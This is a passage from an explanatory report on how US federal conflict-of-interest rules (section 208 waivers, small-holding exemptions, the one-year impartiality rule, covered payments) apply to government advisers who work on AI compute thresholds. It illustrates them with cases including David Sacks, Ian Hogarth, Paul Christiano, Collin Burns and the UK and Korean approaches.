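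Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would directly affect a developer whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, because the developer's extra duties would end. It would also affect the developer's larger rivals. In a similar example in the regulation, a government adviser who reviews a new cancer drug owns stock in the maker of the only competing drug, and the Office treats that stock as an affected interest. Chip makers are a harder case. A higher threshold might lead developers to do more large training runs and so buy more chips, but this depends on how they respond, and an ethics official could reasonably call the link too loose. A rule requiring chips to report their location would affect chip makers directly.

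Besides an official's own financial interests, the law counts those of her spouse, her minor children, her general partners in any business, any organisation where she is an officer, director, trustee or employee, and anyone with whom she is negotiating or has an arrangement about a future job. It does not count those of parents, siblings, adult children or unmarried partners. For a special government employee, the interests of her outside employer often matter most. If she works at a non-profit that tests AI models, and a lower threshold would bring it paying clients, its gain counts as hers. A foundation's wish for stricter rules does not count, because the foundation makes no money from them. A prospective employer's interest counts once negotiations begin, so hoping for a laboratory job doesn't trigger the ban.

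Violations of section 208 carry up to a year in prison, or five years if wilful, but prosecutions are rare. *Acts affecting a personal financial interest*, a page from TRAC, which collects data on federal prosecutions, lists two for the 2026 fiscal year. In practice, section 208 works almost entirely through ethics officials, who tell people to sell their shares or stay out of the matter.

### Whether a threshold is a particular matter

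These rules apply only when the adviser is working on a particular matter, which must focus on specific parties or an identifiable class of them. Part 2640 therefore excludes broad policy aimed at a large and diverse group. For example, a regulation that applies only to meat-packing plants is a particular matter, but a change to safety rules for every employer in the country is not. A bill for broad health reform is not a particular matter either, but a regulation that carries out one section of it by capping prescription drug prices is, because it focuses on drug companies.

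On these examples, revising an AI threshold is clearly a particular matter. A federal rule with a 10^26 threshold would impose duties only on the developers of very large models. So few models were above that line in 2025, or even above 10^25, that anyone in the field could have listed the companies. The Office of Government Ethics' *The Nettlesome Question of Particular Matters of General Applicability* (2014), a training handout, tells officials to ask how narrow the matter's focus is and then whether they can distinguish the class from the general population. Guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services adds that the government reads "particular matter" broadly and that an industry can be such a class. Growth in the number of covered models wouldn't change the answer, since the examples include meat-packing plants, which far outnumber frontier laboratories.

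The test is whom a rule is directed at, so an adviser who wanted to keep her shares could not rely on the argument that AI now affects every business. Meat-packing rules affect everybody who eats meat, but they are directed at meat-packing companies.

Advice given at an early stage is less likely to involve a particular matter. Advising the president on whether the country should regulate advanced AI at all resembles the Council of Economic Advisers' work on economic growth, which the regulation treats as too broad to be a particular matter. Once the discussion turns to duties for the developers of the largest models, it concerns a specific class of companies. In the regulation's foreign policy example, planning the response to an invasion is too broad, but deciding whether to close one oil pipeline is not. A single meeting on AI policy could easily move from the broad question to the narrow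 one, and an adviser with shares would have to notice the change and leave the room.

Part 2640 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) also separates particular matters "involving specific parties", such as a contract, an investigation or a request for a ruling, from those "of general applicability", which focus on a class without naming anyone. Changing a threshold is a matter of general applicability, probably even when only one company is near it. Deciding whether to exempt that company's model involves a specific party. The exemptions for small shareholdings are more generous for general matters, and a waiver may cover only general matters.

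### Small holdings, listed and unlisted

An official may work on a matter of general applicability if she, her spouse and her minor children together own no more than $25,000 of stock in any one affected company and no more than $50,000 in all affected companies. If companies are parties to the matter, the limit is $15,000 in all the parties combined. If the matter also affects companies that are not parties, the limit is $25,000 in all affected companies, including the parties. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the $15,000 limit from $5,000. These figures are from the 2009 edition of the Code, and the Office can change them by regulation, so an adviser should check the current text.

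The stock exemptions apply only to publicly traded securities. OpenAI and Anthropic were unlisted at the start of October 2026, so the exemptions did not cover a former employee who had kept even a few hundred dollars' worth of shares in either company. The table applies the limits to an adviser with a single $20,000 stake and no other relevant holdings in the family.

| Stake of $20,000 | Revising the threshold for all developers | Deciding a case about that company | Deciding a rival's case that directly affects that company |
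|---|---|---|---|
| Unlisted laboratory | Must stay out | Must stay out | Must stay out |
| The same laboratory after listing | May take part | Must stay out: over $15,000 | May take part |
| Listed chip maker | May take part | Must stay out: over $15,000 | May take part |

The middle row assumes that her shares are of the class that trades on the exchange. Listing would then let her work on the threshold from the same day she could first see what her stake was worth. She would have to watch the price, since a rise of a little more than 25% would take her over $25,000. The regulation suggests a standing order to a broker to sell any excess, but staff shares often come with a ban on selling for some months after a listing. If the price took her over the limit during that time, she would have to stay out of the work or obtain a waiver.

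The $50,000 limit applies to the combined holdings of an adviser and her spouse in all affected companies. The adviser could own $20,000 in the newly listed laboratory and $20,000 in the chip maker and still work on the threshold. If her husband owned $12,000 in a cloud company that trains its own large models, the total would be $52,000, and she would be over the limit if all three companies were affected. If the chip maker was not affected, the total that counts would be $32,000 and she could take part.

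Conflict-of-interest rules presumably treat unlisted stock harshly because its price is hard to check, it is hard to sell, and a private company is usually small enough for a single rule to change its fortunes. That last reason applies poorly to frontier laboratories. A $20,000 stake in a private company worth hundreds of billions of dollars gives an adviser no more reason to bend her advice than the same stake in a listed company of that size. A rule for AI advisers could sensibly exempt small stakes in very large private companies, valuing them at the price in the latest funding round.

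An official may own any amount of a diversified mutual fund (one with no stated policy of concentrating on an industry), even if AI companies and chip makers make up much of its value. The limit for sector funds, such as those that buy only semiconductor stocks, is $50,000 across all funds in the same sector. Neither exemption covers venture capital funds, because they are not registered mutual funds.

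The regulation lets an employee of a tax-exempt organisation act on matters that affect shares in its endowment. The shares must be publicly traded, the employee must have no say over the investments, and the organisation must have no other substantial relationship with the company. If these conditions are met, a university scientist can advise on chips even though her employer's endowment holds Nvidia stock. If the endowment held unlisted shares in an AI laboratory, the exemption wouldn't cover her advice on thresholds.

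The most generous exemption covers salaries. A special government employee on a federal advisory committee may work on a matter of general applicability that affects her outside employer, as long as it affects the employer only as a member of a class. In the regulation's example, a chemist whose company is developing an AIDS vaccine helps a committee write standards for AIDS vaccine trials. A scientist from a frontier laboratory could likewise sit on a committee that advises on a compute threshold without a waiver, unless the change would affect her employer in some special way, as it might well if only one or two companies were near the threshold. The exemption doesn't cover stock in the employer, which seems strange, because a salary from the laboratory is usually a much stronger tie than a few thousand dollars of its shares.

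### Two kinds of waiver

Any official can seek a waiver under section 208(b)(1). She must first describe the matter and fully disclose her interest to the person responsible for her appointment. That person may decide, in writing and before she acts, that her stake is too small to be "deemed likely to affect the integrity" of her work. Under the Office's guidance, agencies should consider, among other things, the value of the holding, its share of her total assets, how much discretion she would have and how sensitive the matter is.

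Waivers under section 208(b)(3) are only for special government employees who serve on federal advisory committees or are being considered for one. To grant a waiver, the appointing official reviews the person's financial disclosure report and certifies that the need for their services outweighs the potential for a conflict of interest.

The two tests can lead to different results for the same expert. For example, a leading specialist in compute measurement might own $3 million of shares in a laboratory, most of her wealth. An honest official could hardly call that interest insubstantial under (b)(1). Under (b)(3), he could admit that it was large and still appoint her to a committee because nobody else could do the work. The (b)(3) test is more transparent, because the official must accept that a conflict may exist and explain why the government should take the risk. But agencies may be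 tempted to call every expert indispensable, so a certificate should name the alternatives the agency considered.

Both kinds of waiver are available to the public on request, although the agency may withhold anything exempt under freedom of information law. This makes the American system more open than the Scientific Panel's, at least for people who know that a waiver exists.

### What David Sacks sold and kept

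David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures, served as President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from the start of the second term. When Trump announced the appointment, Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported that Sacks would not have to sell or publicly disclose his assets, because he would be a special government employee, but would have to recuse himself from matters that could affect them. He did sell substantial assets, and the White House excused him from much of the recusal.

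Sacks and his firm first sold more than $200 million of cryptocurrency-related holdings, at least $85 million of it his own, according to *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). The holdings included Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, shares in the trading companies Coinbase and Robinhood, and interests in crypto funds such as Multicoin Capital (Dolor, 2025, *David Sacks and Craft Ventures Sell $200,000,000 Worth of Crypto-Related Investments*).

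The White House counsel, David Warrington, granted a waiver for the rest on 5 March 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren's letter questioning the Office of Government Ethics cites the waiver page by page (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Through Craft, Sacks still had stakes in private crypto companies that he could not easily sell, which made up less than 3.8% of his investment assets. He also had interests in funds that held digital assets or might buy them later. The White House accepted that his work could change the value of these investments, but reasoned that they were a small enough part of his wealth to pass the (b)(1) test. The operative sentence, quoted by The Lever, waives any conflict over "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". A waiver with the same wording for AI would let its holder advise on moving a compute threshold, but not on whether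 the threshold applied to one company's model.

In June, according to a White House memo reported by Axios (2025), Sacks was also selling his holdings in companies that build foundation models and in the largest data-centre operators, including xAI and Meta. By December he had sold his Amazon holdings too, but public documents showed that he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI, according to KIOS's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025), a National Public Radio report. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, names the AI coding company Replit among Craft's investments.

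For advice on thresholds, the sales reduced Sacks's conflict of interest more than one would expect from the figure of 400. He sold stakes in companies that train very large models, which a change in a threshold would have affected directly. Most of the firms he kept probably train nothing near 10^25 FLOP and buy access to other companies' models, so a change would affect them only indirectly. The remaining holdings are a bigger problem for other parts of his work. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, which Sacks had advocated, telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that it considered onerous. Many such laws cover deepfakes or what companies must disclose about their AI systems, so they could affect firms that have never trained a large model.

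Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked rigorous and objective analysis. She compared them to a presidential pardon in advance and said they were meant to let Sacks profit from his position. Section 208 partly supports the comparison, because the ban doesn't apply to someone with a valid waiver, so there is nothing to prosecute. Her claim about the purpose is harder to establish, because Sacks gave up money by selling, which is evidence against it.

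The weakest part of the White House's reasoning is its use of a percentage. For every $1 billion in investment assets, 3.8% is $38 million, which most people would consider worth protecting. The percentage shows that he would stay rich if the holdings failed, but not that he would be indifferent to their value. Outsiders also couldn't check the figure because his financial disclosure form was not public, as Warren pointed out when she asked for its release.

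Sacks replied on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of positions in promising companies and that the job had cost him a large amount of money. He also said that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers and found no conflict in his firm's investments. The March waiver describes a smaller role for the Office. By Warren's account, the White House stated that it had consulted the Office, as the law requires, but had made the decision itself. The Lever noted that Trump had fired the Office's Senate-confirmed director a month earlier, and Warren asked whether the consultation came before or after the firing. Sacks's claim about approval might be right for his AI holdings, but an outsider would need to see the Office's own advice to check it.

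In September 2025 eight Democratic and independent members of Congress also challenged his status. They wrote to him that it was the 167th business day of the administration, and asked how many days he had served towards his yearly limit of 130 (Office of Senator Warren, 2025). Craft had said that he split his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said that it counted only the days on which he did government work. Going over the limit would not by itself cancel a (b)(1) waiver, which any official can receive, but it would matter for his position at Craft. A separate law bars regular employees, but not special government employees, from being paid by outsiders for their government work.

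Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, told National Public Radio that he was troubled less by the conflicts of interest than by Sacks's judgement, which he thought ignored public safety. If Bannon is right, selling every share would not have helped. Sacks has himself accused Anthropic and AI safety groups of trying to capture the regulators.

He was stepping back from daily White House work by June 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), but the Revolving Door Project still listed him in July as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Because the council is a federal advisory committee, the White House could now justify a waiver for him under (b)(3) as well, by arguing that it needs his services.

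### Lawful holdings that still look bad

Sacks's portfolio was unusually large, but ties to AI companies are common in the administration. In 2026 the news organisation ProPublica searched the financial disclosures of Trump's political appointees. It found 380 who had stock in Nvidia or another financial tie to it, either themselves or through a spouse. More than 320 had ties to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and more than 240 to Meta.

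These counts are of very little use for understanding advice on thresholds, because they include small and large holdings, some people appear in more than one count, and many of the appointees have jobs unrelated to AI. They do show that stakes in AI companies are common enough that an ethics official will have to consider them for a large share of the people in any meeting on AI policy.

ProPublica's main example is Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, whose department manages public land that could house data centres. Much of his wealth is in Arthur Ventures, an investment firm he co-founded. Save Our Parks, a public lands campaign group, calculated that between $18.1 million and $64.4 million of that wealth was in AI companies. He resigned his positions at the firm but kept the investments. Several ethics professors and lawyers told ProPublica that this appeared acceptable under the criminal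 law, which an official would break by, for example, approving a permit for a company in which he was substantially invested. His department said that he had met his ethics obligations and that investments did not drive his decisions.

Other federal ethics rules require officials to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but carry no criminal penalties. Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, said these rules should keep Burgum from promoting data centres on federal land. Richard Painter, who was President George W. Bush's chief ethics lawyer, said Burgum would have had to recuse himself during that administration.

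The gap between the criminal law and the appearance rules is wider for threshold advisers than Burgum's case suggests. The main rule on impartiality, section 2635.502 of the federal ethics regulations, deals mostly with matters that involve specific parties, while changing a threshold is a matter of general applicability. The criminal ban doesn't cover an adviser whose brother runs a laboratory's policy team or whose unmarried partner owns shares in it, and the impartiality rule doesn't clearly require her to stay out of a threshold revision. She still has a general duty to try to avoid the appearance of wrongdoing, and is encouraged to consult her agency if she is worried. An agency that wants these advisers to stay out of threshold revisions should write that into their terms of appointment.

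A spokesperson for Steve Pearce, the director of the Bureau of Land Management, complained to ProPublica that critics were confusing lawful disclosure of holdings with a conflict. That is a fair point about counts based on disclosures, but it is less persuasive for Pearce himself. He pledged to sell many of his AI investments, but not his interest in Titan Development, a company that has managed land purchases for data centres, while his bureau was reviewing applications to build them.

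### Selling, and what makes it hard

Under section 208, an official can work on a matter once she has sold the asset that caused the conflict. An agency can order a sale if it finds a substantial conflict between the holding and her duties. Selling is more reliable than recusal because nobody has to keep checking which matters she should avoid. David Bernhardt, interior secretary in Trump's first term, had so many potential conflicts that he reportedly carried a card listing them.

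The United Kingdom opted for the sale of shares when it appointed Ian Hogarth in June 2023 to chair its AI taskforce, the forerunner of its AI Safety Institute. He had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models and in those that made safety tools for them. Holdings in the second group also create a conflict, because a shareholder in a firm that sells safety tests has a reason to exaggerate the danger. The sale did not remove every tie, as Hogarth was also a co-founder of Plural, a venture capital firm.

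A dispute in California a year later concerned shares of this kind. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. He had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. Critics pointed out that the bill could bring Gray Swan customers, especially because it would have required developers to hire outside auditors. In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he would give up his stake, and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

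Hendrycks was campaigning for the bill as a private citizen, so no ethics law required him to sell. The case shows that shares can give an adviser a reason to favour a lower threshold as well as a higher one. A rule limited to shares in frontier laboratories would miss shares that favour a lower threshold. Section 208 covers both, because it counts any potential gain or loss, whatever the company does. Hendrycks still publicly supported the bill after giving up his stake, because of a belief about the danger of advanced AI that he had held before Gray Swan existed.

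People who have worked at laboratories often cannot sell so quickly. Much of their pay comes as stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. To use them, the holder must pay that price, and perhaps tax on a gain she has not yet realized. She may then be able to sell the unlisted shares only with the company's consent, or when it arranges a sale for its staff. The regulation's list of "securities" also does not mention options, so an adviser with $2,000 of options in a listed company can't safely rely on the small-holding exemptions that would cover $2,000 of its stock.

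Unvested shares, which an employee earns by staying for a set time, create a worse conflict of interest than vested ones. Employees cannot sell them and usually lose them if they resign. Someone who takes leave from a laboratory to advise the government may keep earning them every month, which ties her more closely to the company's future than shares she already owns would. Only giving them up fully removes the conflict, and that could cost her the equivalent of several years of government salary.

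Tax adds to the expense of selling. A regular federal employee whom the government directs to sell can defer tax on the gain if she gets a certificate before the sale and puts the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds. Special government employees, who include most of the outside experts an agency would want for a few days a month, cannot get this deferral. An expert who sells for $20,000 a stake that cost her $1,000 would owe $3,800 at a 20% rate, so she may reasonably prefer to stay out of the matter or ask for a waiver.

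Stakes in venture funds are the hardest to sell. Outside investors generally need the manager's permission to transfer their share and may have to wait years for the fund to sell its companies. For a general partner such as Sacks, section 208 also counts the financial interests of his partners and his firm as his own, so selling his personal stake in a company would not end the conflict while Craft still owned shares in it.

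## Hiring advisers from AI laboratories

An engineer who has left an AI laboratory and no longer holds its stock normally has no financial interest under section 208, even though she may have helped to train the model that the government now wants to test. In the United States, the impartiality rule, section 2635.502, covers such ties, but only for one year after she leaves the job.

### A year away from the old employer's cases

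Under the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025), an official has a "covered relationship" with anyone she has served within the last year as an employee, consultant, contractor, director or trustee, among other roles. The length of service does not matter, so a three-week consultancy counts. She also has a covered relationship with a company where her spouse, parent or child works, and with any organisation in which she takes an active part. She would therefore have one with a group that campaigns on AI safety if she chaired one of its committees, but not if she only donated to it.

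An official's relationship with a former employer matters only when that employer is a party to a particular matter or represents a party. The official must then consider whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question her impartiality. If so, she may not take part in the matter unless her agency authorizes it. An ethics official can also review the question on their own initiative and may reach a different conclusion.

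The year runs from the day an engineer resigns from the laboratory, so one who leaves in March and joins CAISI in December could work on her old employer's cases after only three months in government.

One of the regulation's examples resembles the case of a laboratory recruit. The Securities and Exchange Commission assigns a new employee to an insider-trading investigation of the brokerage house he has just left. Although he has cut all financial ties to the firm, the investigation is so sensitive that the agency may be unable to justify his taking part. It might still let him review one of the firm's routine filings. An AI agency could similarly keep a recruit off an investigation into whether his former laboratory understated its training compute, but let him check that its notification form is complete.

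To clear someone, the agency must decide that the government's interest in her participation outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may question the integrity of its work. It can consider the nature of the relationship, the financial effect on the former employer, how much discretion she would have, how sensitive the matter is, whether changing her duties could reduce the problem, and how hard it would be to reassign the work. It may not consider her reputation for honesty. In a small unit that tests AI models, the work is nearly always hard to reassign, so clearance could easily become routine. The agency doesn't have to put its decision in writing unless she asks, but an agency that relied on many clearances would do well to record them all.

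The neighbouring provisions, copied in CustomsMobile's *Overview*, treat an exemption or waiver under section 208 as clearance under the impartiality rule as well. Read literally, they would let a former employee who kept $10,000 of her old laboratory's listed stock, which is within the limit for small holdings, work on its cases at once, while a colleague who sold everything would have to wait until the year is over. An ethics official would presumably read the exemption as covering only the shares.

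### Payments for joining the government

A longer ban applies if a laboratory pays someone extra for entering public service. Section 2635.503 covers any payment worth more than $10,000, in cash or shares, that an employer decides on after learning that the person is a candidate for a government post or has accepted one. Payments under the employer's ordinary programme don't count. The recipient must stay out of cases to which the former employer is a party for two years from the day she receives the payment. Such a payment is now called a "covered payment", and was called an "extraordinary payment" in earlier versions of the rule.

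In the regulation's example, a company gives a departing vice-president his normal severance and a further $50,000 because he is to become an ambassador. Only the $50,000 triggers the ban. The agency need not consider what a reasonable person would think. Only the agency's head or a delegate can waive the ban, and they must do so in writing after finding that the sum was too small to raise doubts about impartiality.

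Laboratories pay their staff largely in shares that vest over several years, so the covered payment they are most likely to receive is permission to keep unvested shares. If the company's written plan lets everyone with four years' service keep them, the ban doesn't apply. It does apply if the plan favours people who leave for government, or if the board makes an exception for one engineer. While that engineer held the shares, section 208 would normally keep her out of threshold revisions as well as the laboratory's own cases. After selling them, she could work on the threshold, but the two-year ban on the laboratory's cases would continue.

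### One engineer, two questions

Suppose an engineer resigned from laboratory A on 1 September 2026 and joined CAISI on 1 October. She has sold her shares and received no special payment. Suppose also that a federal law imposes extra duties above 10^26 FLOP of training compute. CAISI asks her whether the count should include reinforcement learning, which affects laboratories A, B and C alike. CAISI then asks her whether A's newest model crosses the threshold.

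She can answer the first question on her first day, because no company is a party to it. In a similar example from section 2635.503, an official who took a covered payment from a coal mine operator may not help decide whether that operator must restore a particular site, but may help draft restoration legislation for all coal mines.

She cannot work on the second question until 1 September 2027 unless the agency clears her, because A is a party to a decision about its own model. CAISI could clear her for a limited role, such as explaining the layout of A's training records to a colleague who then makes the finding. Any confidentiality agreement she signed with A would still apply.

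Suppose A used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the initial training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. A has the extra duties only if reinforcement learning counts, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Her advice on the general question could therefore decide whether A has those duties. The impartiality rule would not prevent her from giving that advice, only from calculating A's total afterwards.

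One reason to treat general rules more leniently is that they also bind a company's rivals. Another is that agencies would lose much of their expertise if people had to stay out of every rule affecting an industry they once worked in. These reasons are weaker when the industry consists of three companies. CAISI could also give the question to someone else, since the regulations let supervisors withhold work because of appearances that the rule doesn't cover.

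| The engineer's position | Should reinforcement learning count, for all developers? | Does A's newest model cross the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Left A one month ago, with no shares or special payment | May advise | Must stay out until a year after resigning, unless cleared |
| Left A 13 months ago, with no shares or special payment | May advise | May advise |
| Left A one month ago with a covered payment, since sold | May advise | Must stay out until two years after the payment, unless the agency head waives the ban |
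| Left A 13 months ago but still owns $20,000 of its unlisted shares | Must stay out unless she gets a waiver | Must stay out unless she gets a waiver |

If CAISI asked her about B's newest model instead, A would not be a party and the one-year rule would not apply. B might well object to a rival's recent employee reading its training records. A catch-all in the regulation lets officials who are worried about other circumstances, such as this one, use the same procedure. In the regulation's example, an official testing a jet engine could justifiably decide to stop because his lifelong best friend runs the division that makes it.

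### No ethics pledge in force

Presidents have often added to these rules by requiring political appointees to sign an ethics pledge. Sludge (2026) reported in July that President Trump had rescinded President Biden's pledge on his first day back in office and had not revived the one from his own first term. When PolitiFact asked earlier that year whether new limits were coming on the jobs federal employees can take after leaving government, the White House gave no information.

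The Department of the Interior's *Summary of Ethics Pledge for Political Appointees Executive Order No. 13989* describes the promise Biden's appointees made to stay out of any case involving a former employer for two years after appointment, if they had served that employer in the two years before. Had the engineer been a political appointee, this pledge would have kept her out of A's cases until 1 October 2028, 13 months longer than the ordinary rule. It would not have kept her out of the threshold revision because, like the ordinary rule, the pledge covered only matters with specific parties.

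Trump's first-term pledge went further in one respect. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, it barred lobbyists who entered government from working on the issue areas on which they had lobbied in the previous two years. An issue area is much wider than a case, so a former laboratory lobbyist who had worked on compute thresholds would presumably have had to avoid the subject. The restriction would not have affected an engineer who had never lobbied.

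In 2024 the Office of Government Ethics declined to write such pledges into its permanent regulations, because each administration may decide what to ask of its own appointees. The ordinary rules therefore matter more now, and they depend on the ethics officials who apply them, who have discretion over clearance under the impartiality rule. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter ethics rules, reports in *The Documented Decline of Ethics and Accountability in Federal Agencies* that there have been fewer ethics officials since 2025, and more political appointees in charge of ethics offices.

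### What the UK AI Security Institute asks

Britain's AI Security Institute recruits from AI laboratories and also tests companies' models before release, so a recruit may soon be asked to examine a former employer's work. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who is also the prime minister's AI adviser, led the governance team at OpenAI. The institute says its more than 100 technical staff come from industry, academic and non-profit laboratories.

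Recruits to the AI Security Institute mostly face the same published entry conditions as any civil servant. The Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert for technical staff, requires a criminal record check and basic security vetting. Recruits are also bound by the Civil Service Code. The advert sets no waiting period before recruits may test a former employer's models and does not mention shares in AI companies. The general management code for civil servants requires them to declare shares and business interests that they could further through their position. Managers can then restrict their work, but recruits have no published equivalent of the American one-year rule to consult before they apply.

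The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* gives the terms on which Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, agreed to sell his AI holdings. His investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI fell directly within the taskforce's scope. He arranged to receive no personal gain from Stability AI and sold the other three holdings at their value in June 2023, when he took the post, so that he would gain nothing from later events. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share inside information with outside interests.

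Fixing the price of unlisted shares at the date of appointment is useful for any adviser who holds them, since finding a buyer may take months. Hogarth could still work at Plural, his venture capital firm, if he stayed out of its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies within the Institute's scope.

The public can read the chair's terms and see his shareholdings because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology publishes registers for board and committee members and for people whom ministers appoint directly (*Registers of interest in DSIT*, 2024). Staff researchers are in neither group, so outsiders would not normally see what they had declared, and the recent employer of the person running a test may not be public.

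### Why governments hire them anyway

Geoffrey Irving, the Institute's chief scientist, led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he took his first government job in 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he encouraged other technical people to follow, partly because he thought coordination was important and under-resourced. The argument for hiring such people is especially strong for work on thresholds because developers report their own training compute. Someone who has kept those records knows what companies tend to leave out, such as abandoned runs or compute used to generate training data. An official who has only read published papers might not think to ask about these omissions.

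The pay makes that knowledge difficult to get any other way. The Institute advertises most technical posts at £65,000 to £145,000, which is generous for the British civil service but far below what leading laboratories pay senior researchers.

A recruit may regard her old laboratory's way of counting compute as the natural one. She may also know its weaknesses so well that she is harder on it than on its rivals. Neither bias reliably ends after a year, and both do more damage if the whole team comes from one laboratory. Hiring mostly from one laboratory also leaves fewer people free to check its models. If a unit has four people who can check training compute, and three of them left laboratory A within the past year, only one can check A's model without special clearance. If the four had come from four different laboratories, at least three could check any given model.

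In June 2025 South Korean President Lee Jae-myung chose Bae Kyung-hoon, who ran LG's AI research arm, as science minister, and Ha Jung-woo, who had led AI work at the internet company Naver, as his senior secretary for AI. Both companies train their own large models. Bae's ministry later wrote the decree that sets a 10^26 FLOP threshold under Korea's AI Basic Act. It also picked LG's and Naver's teams as two of the five that would receive state support to build a national model.

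Korean ethics law requires officials of this rank to sell shares connected with their duties, or hand them to a trustee who sells them, if their family holds more than 30 million won (about $20,000) of such shares. A separate law requires officials to report any employer from the two years before their appointment as a private interest. Selling shares does not remove a minister's loyalty to the institute he built, and recusal is awkward when the institute's main business is his ministry's flagship programme. The threshold was probably the smaller problem, since LG's published models appear to have been trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

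### The objections to Paul Christiano

In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). He had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, and in 2021 he founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose staff later tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. A month before the announcement, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. Its anonymous sources feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Many people in that movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival.

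The impartiality rule had little to do with this complaint. Christiano had left OpenAI about three years earlier, well outside the rule's one-year period. His tie to Anthropic was more recent. He had been a member of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, and gave up that seat when he took the government job. A cautious ethics official would have kept him out of matters involving Anthropic until the spring of 2025, even though he had been a trustee of the trust and not of the company.

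The staff objected mainly to his beliefs. Under a note to section 2635.502, officials need not stay out of a matter because of their "political, religious, or moral views". This limit is sensible because an agency that could exclude people for thinking AI dangerous could also exclude people for thinking it safe. The staff may still have had a fair concern about the range of opinion among the institute's leaders, but the remedy for that is to appoint people who disagree with him. His links to philanthropic funders raise a separate financial question.

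### The removal of Collin Burns

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and most recently at Anthropic, was briefly the Commerce Department's choice to run CAISI in April 2026. Accounts differ on what happened. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that he was still being onboarded when the department chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that Burns was director for four days before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic.

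At the time, the administration was in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's request for unrestricted use of its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a "supply chain risk". A reasonable person could have questioned whether a recent Anthropic employee should run the body that tests its models. The usual remedy would have been for Burns to sell any shares and stay out of Anthropic's cases for the rest of the year, with a deputy deciding them. But CAISI deals with only a few leading laboratories, so losing its director's judgement on one of them would have been a serious limitation, and a department could have hired someone else for that reason.

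Commerce did not give that reason. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Burns's career was also publicly known, so an ordinary conflict check would have revealed the problem before he was offered the post.

An ethics rule, unlike a political loyalty test, treats a tie to a company the same way whether or not the company is in political favour. It would have applied equally to someone arriving from OpenAI or Google, and would have let Burns remove the conflict by selling his holdings, waiting or recusing himself. According to press accounts, he lost the job because of which laboratory he came from, while David Sacks was allowed to keep hundreds of technology investments under waivers. The comparison isn't exact, because Sacks had sold his stakes in the largest model developers and Burns's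 own holdings are not public. Still, the reports suggest a loyalty test. That is a problem for recruitment, because an engineer who could plan around a published one-year rule can't predict whether her former employer will fall out with the president.

Fall, whose background was in government science, left after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Commerce had confirmed his resignation, and NDTV noted that the administration had not disclosed the reason. Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting director.

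### Independence from the White House

By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent director. Two unnamed former officials cited in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and by August members of Congress were asking why. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

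Critics quoted in the report worry that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring more prominence and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Both views could be right. The evidence for the reporting arrangement comes from anonymous accounts, and nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding.

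The rules on former employers and shares do not protect against this kind of pressure. A staff member with no ties to any laboratory can still have a superior who wants a particular answer, and following that superior's instructions is ordinarily part of the job. The pressure could favour the whole industry or, as the treatment of Anthropic suggests, work against one company. A company that had persuaded the White House could also influence the centre this way, even if none of the centre's staff had a conflict to declare.

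Congress could help protect the director with a fixed term and a rule allowing dismissal only for stated reasons, although the courts may not allow this limit on the president's power. According to MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law making the centre a permanent unit of its parent agency. That would make it harder to abolish, but it would still answer to the Commerce secretary and, through him, to the president. A legal duty to publish test results and methods would more directly reduce the risk that officials suppress a finding. Congress was able to ask about the missing reports in August because the centre had published earlier ones.

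## Advisers who leave for AI laboratories

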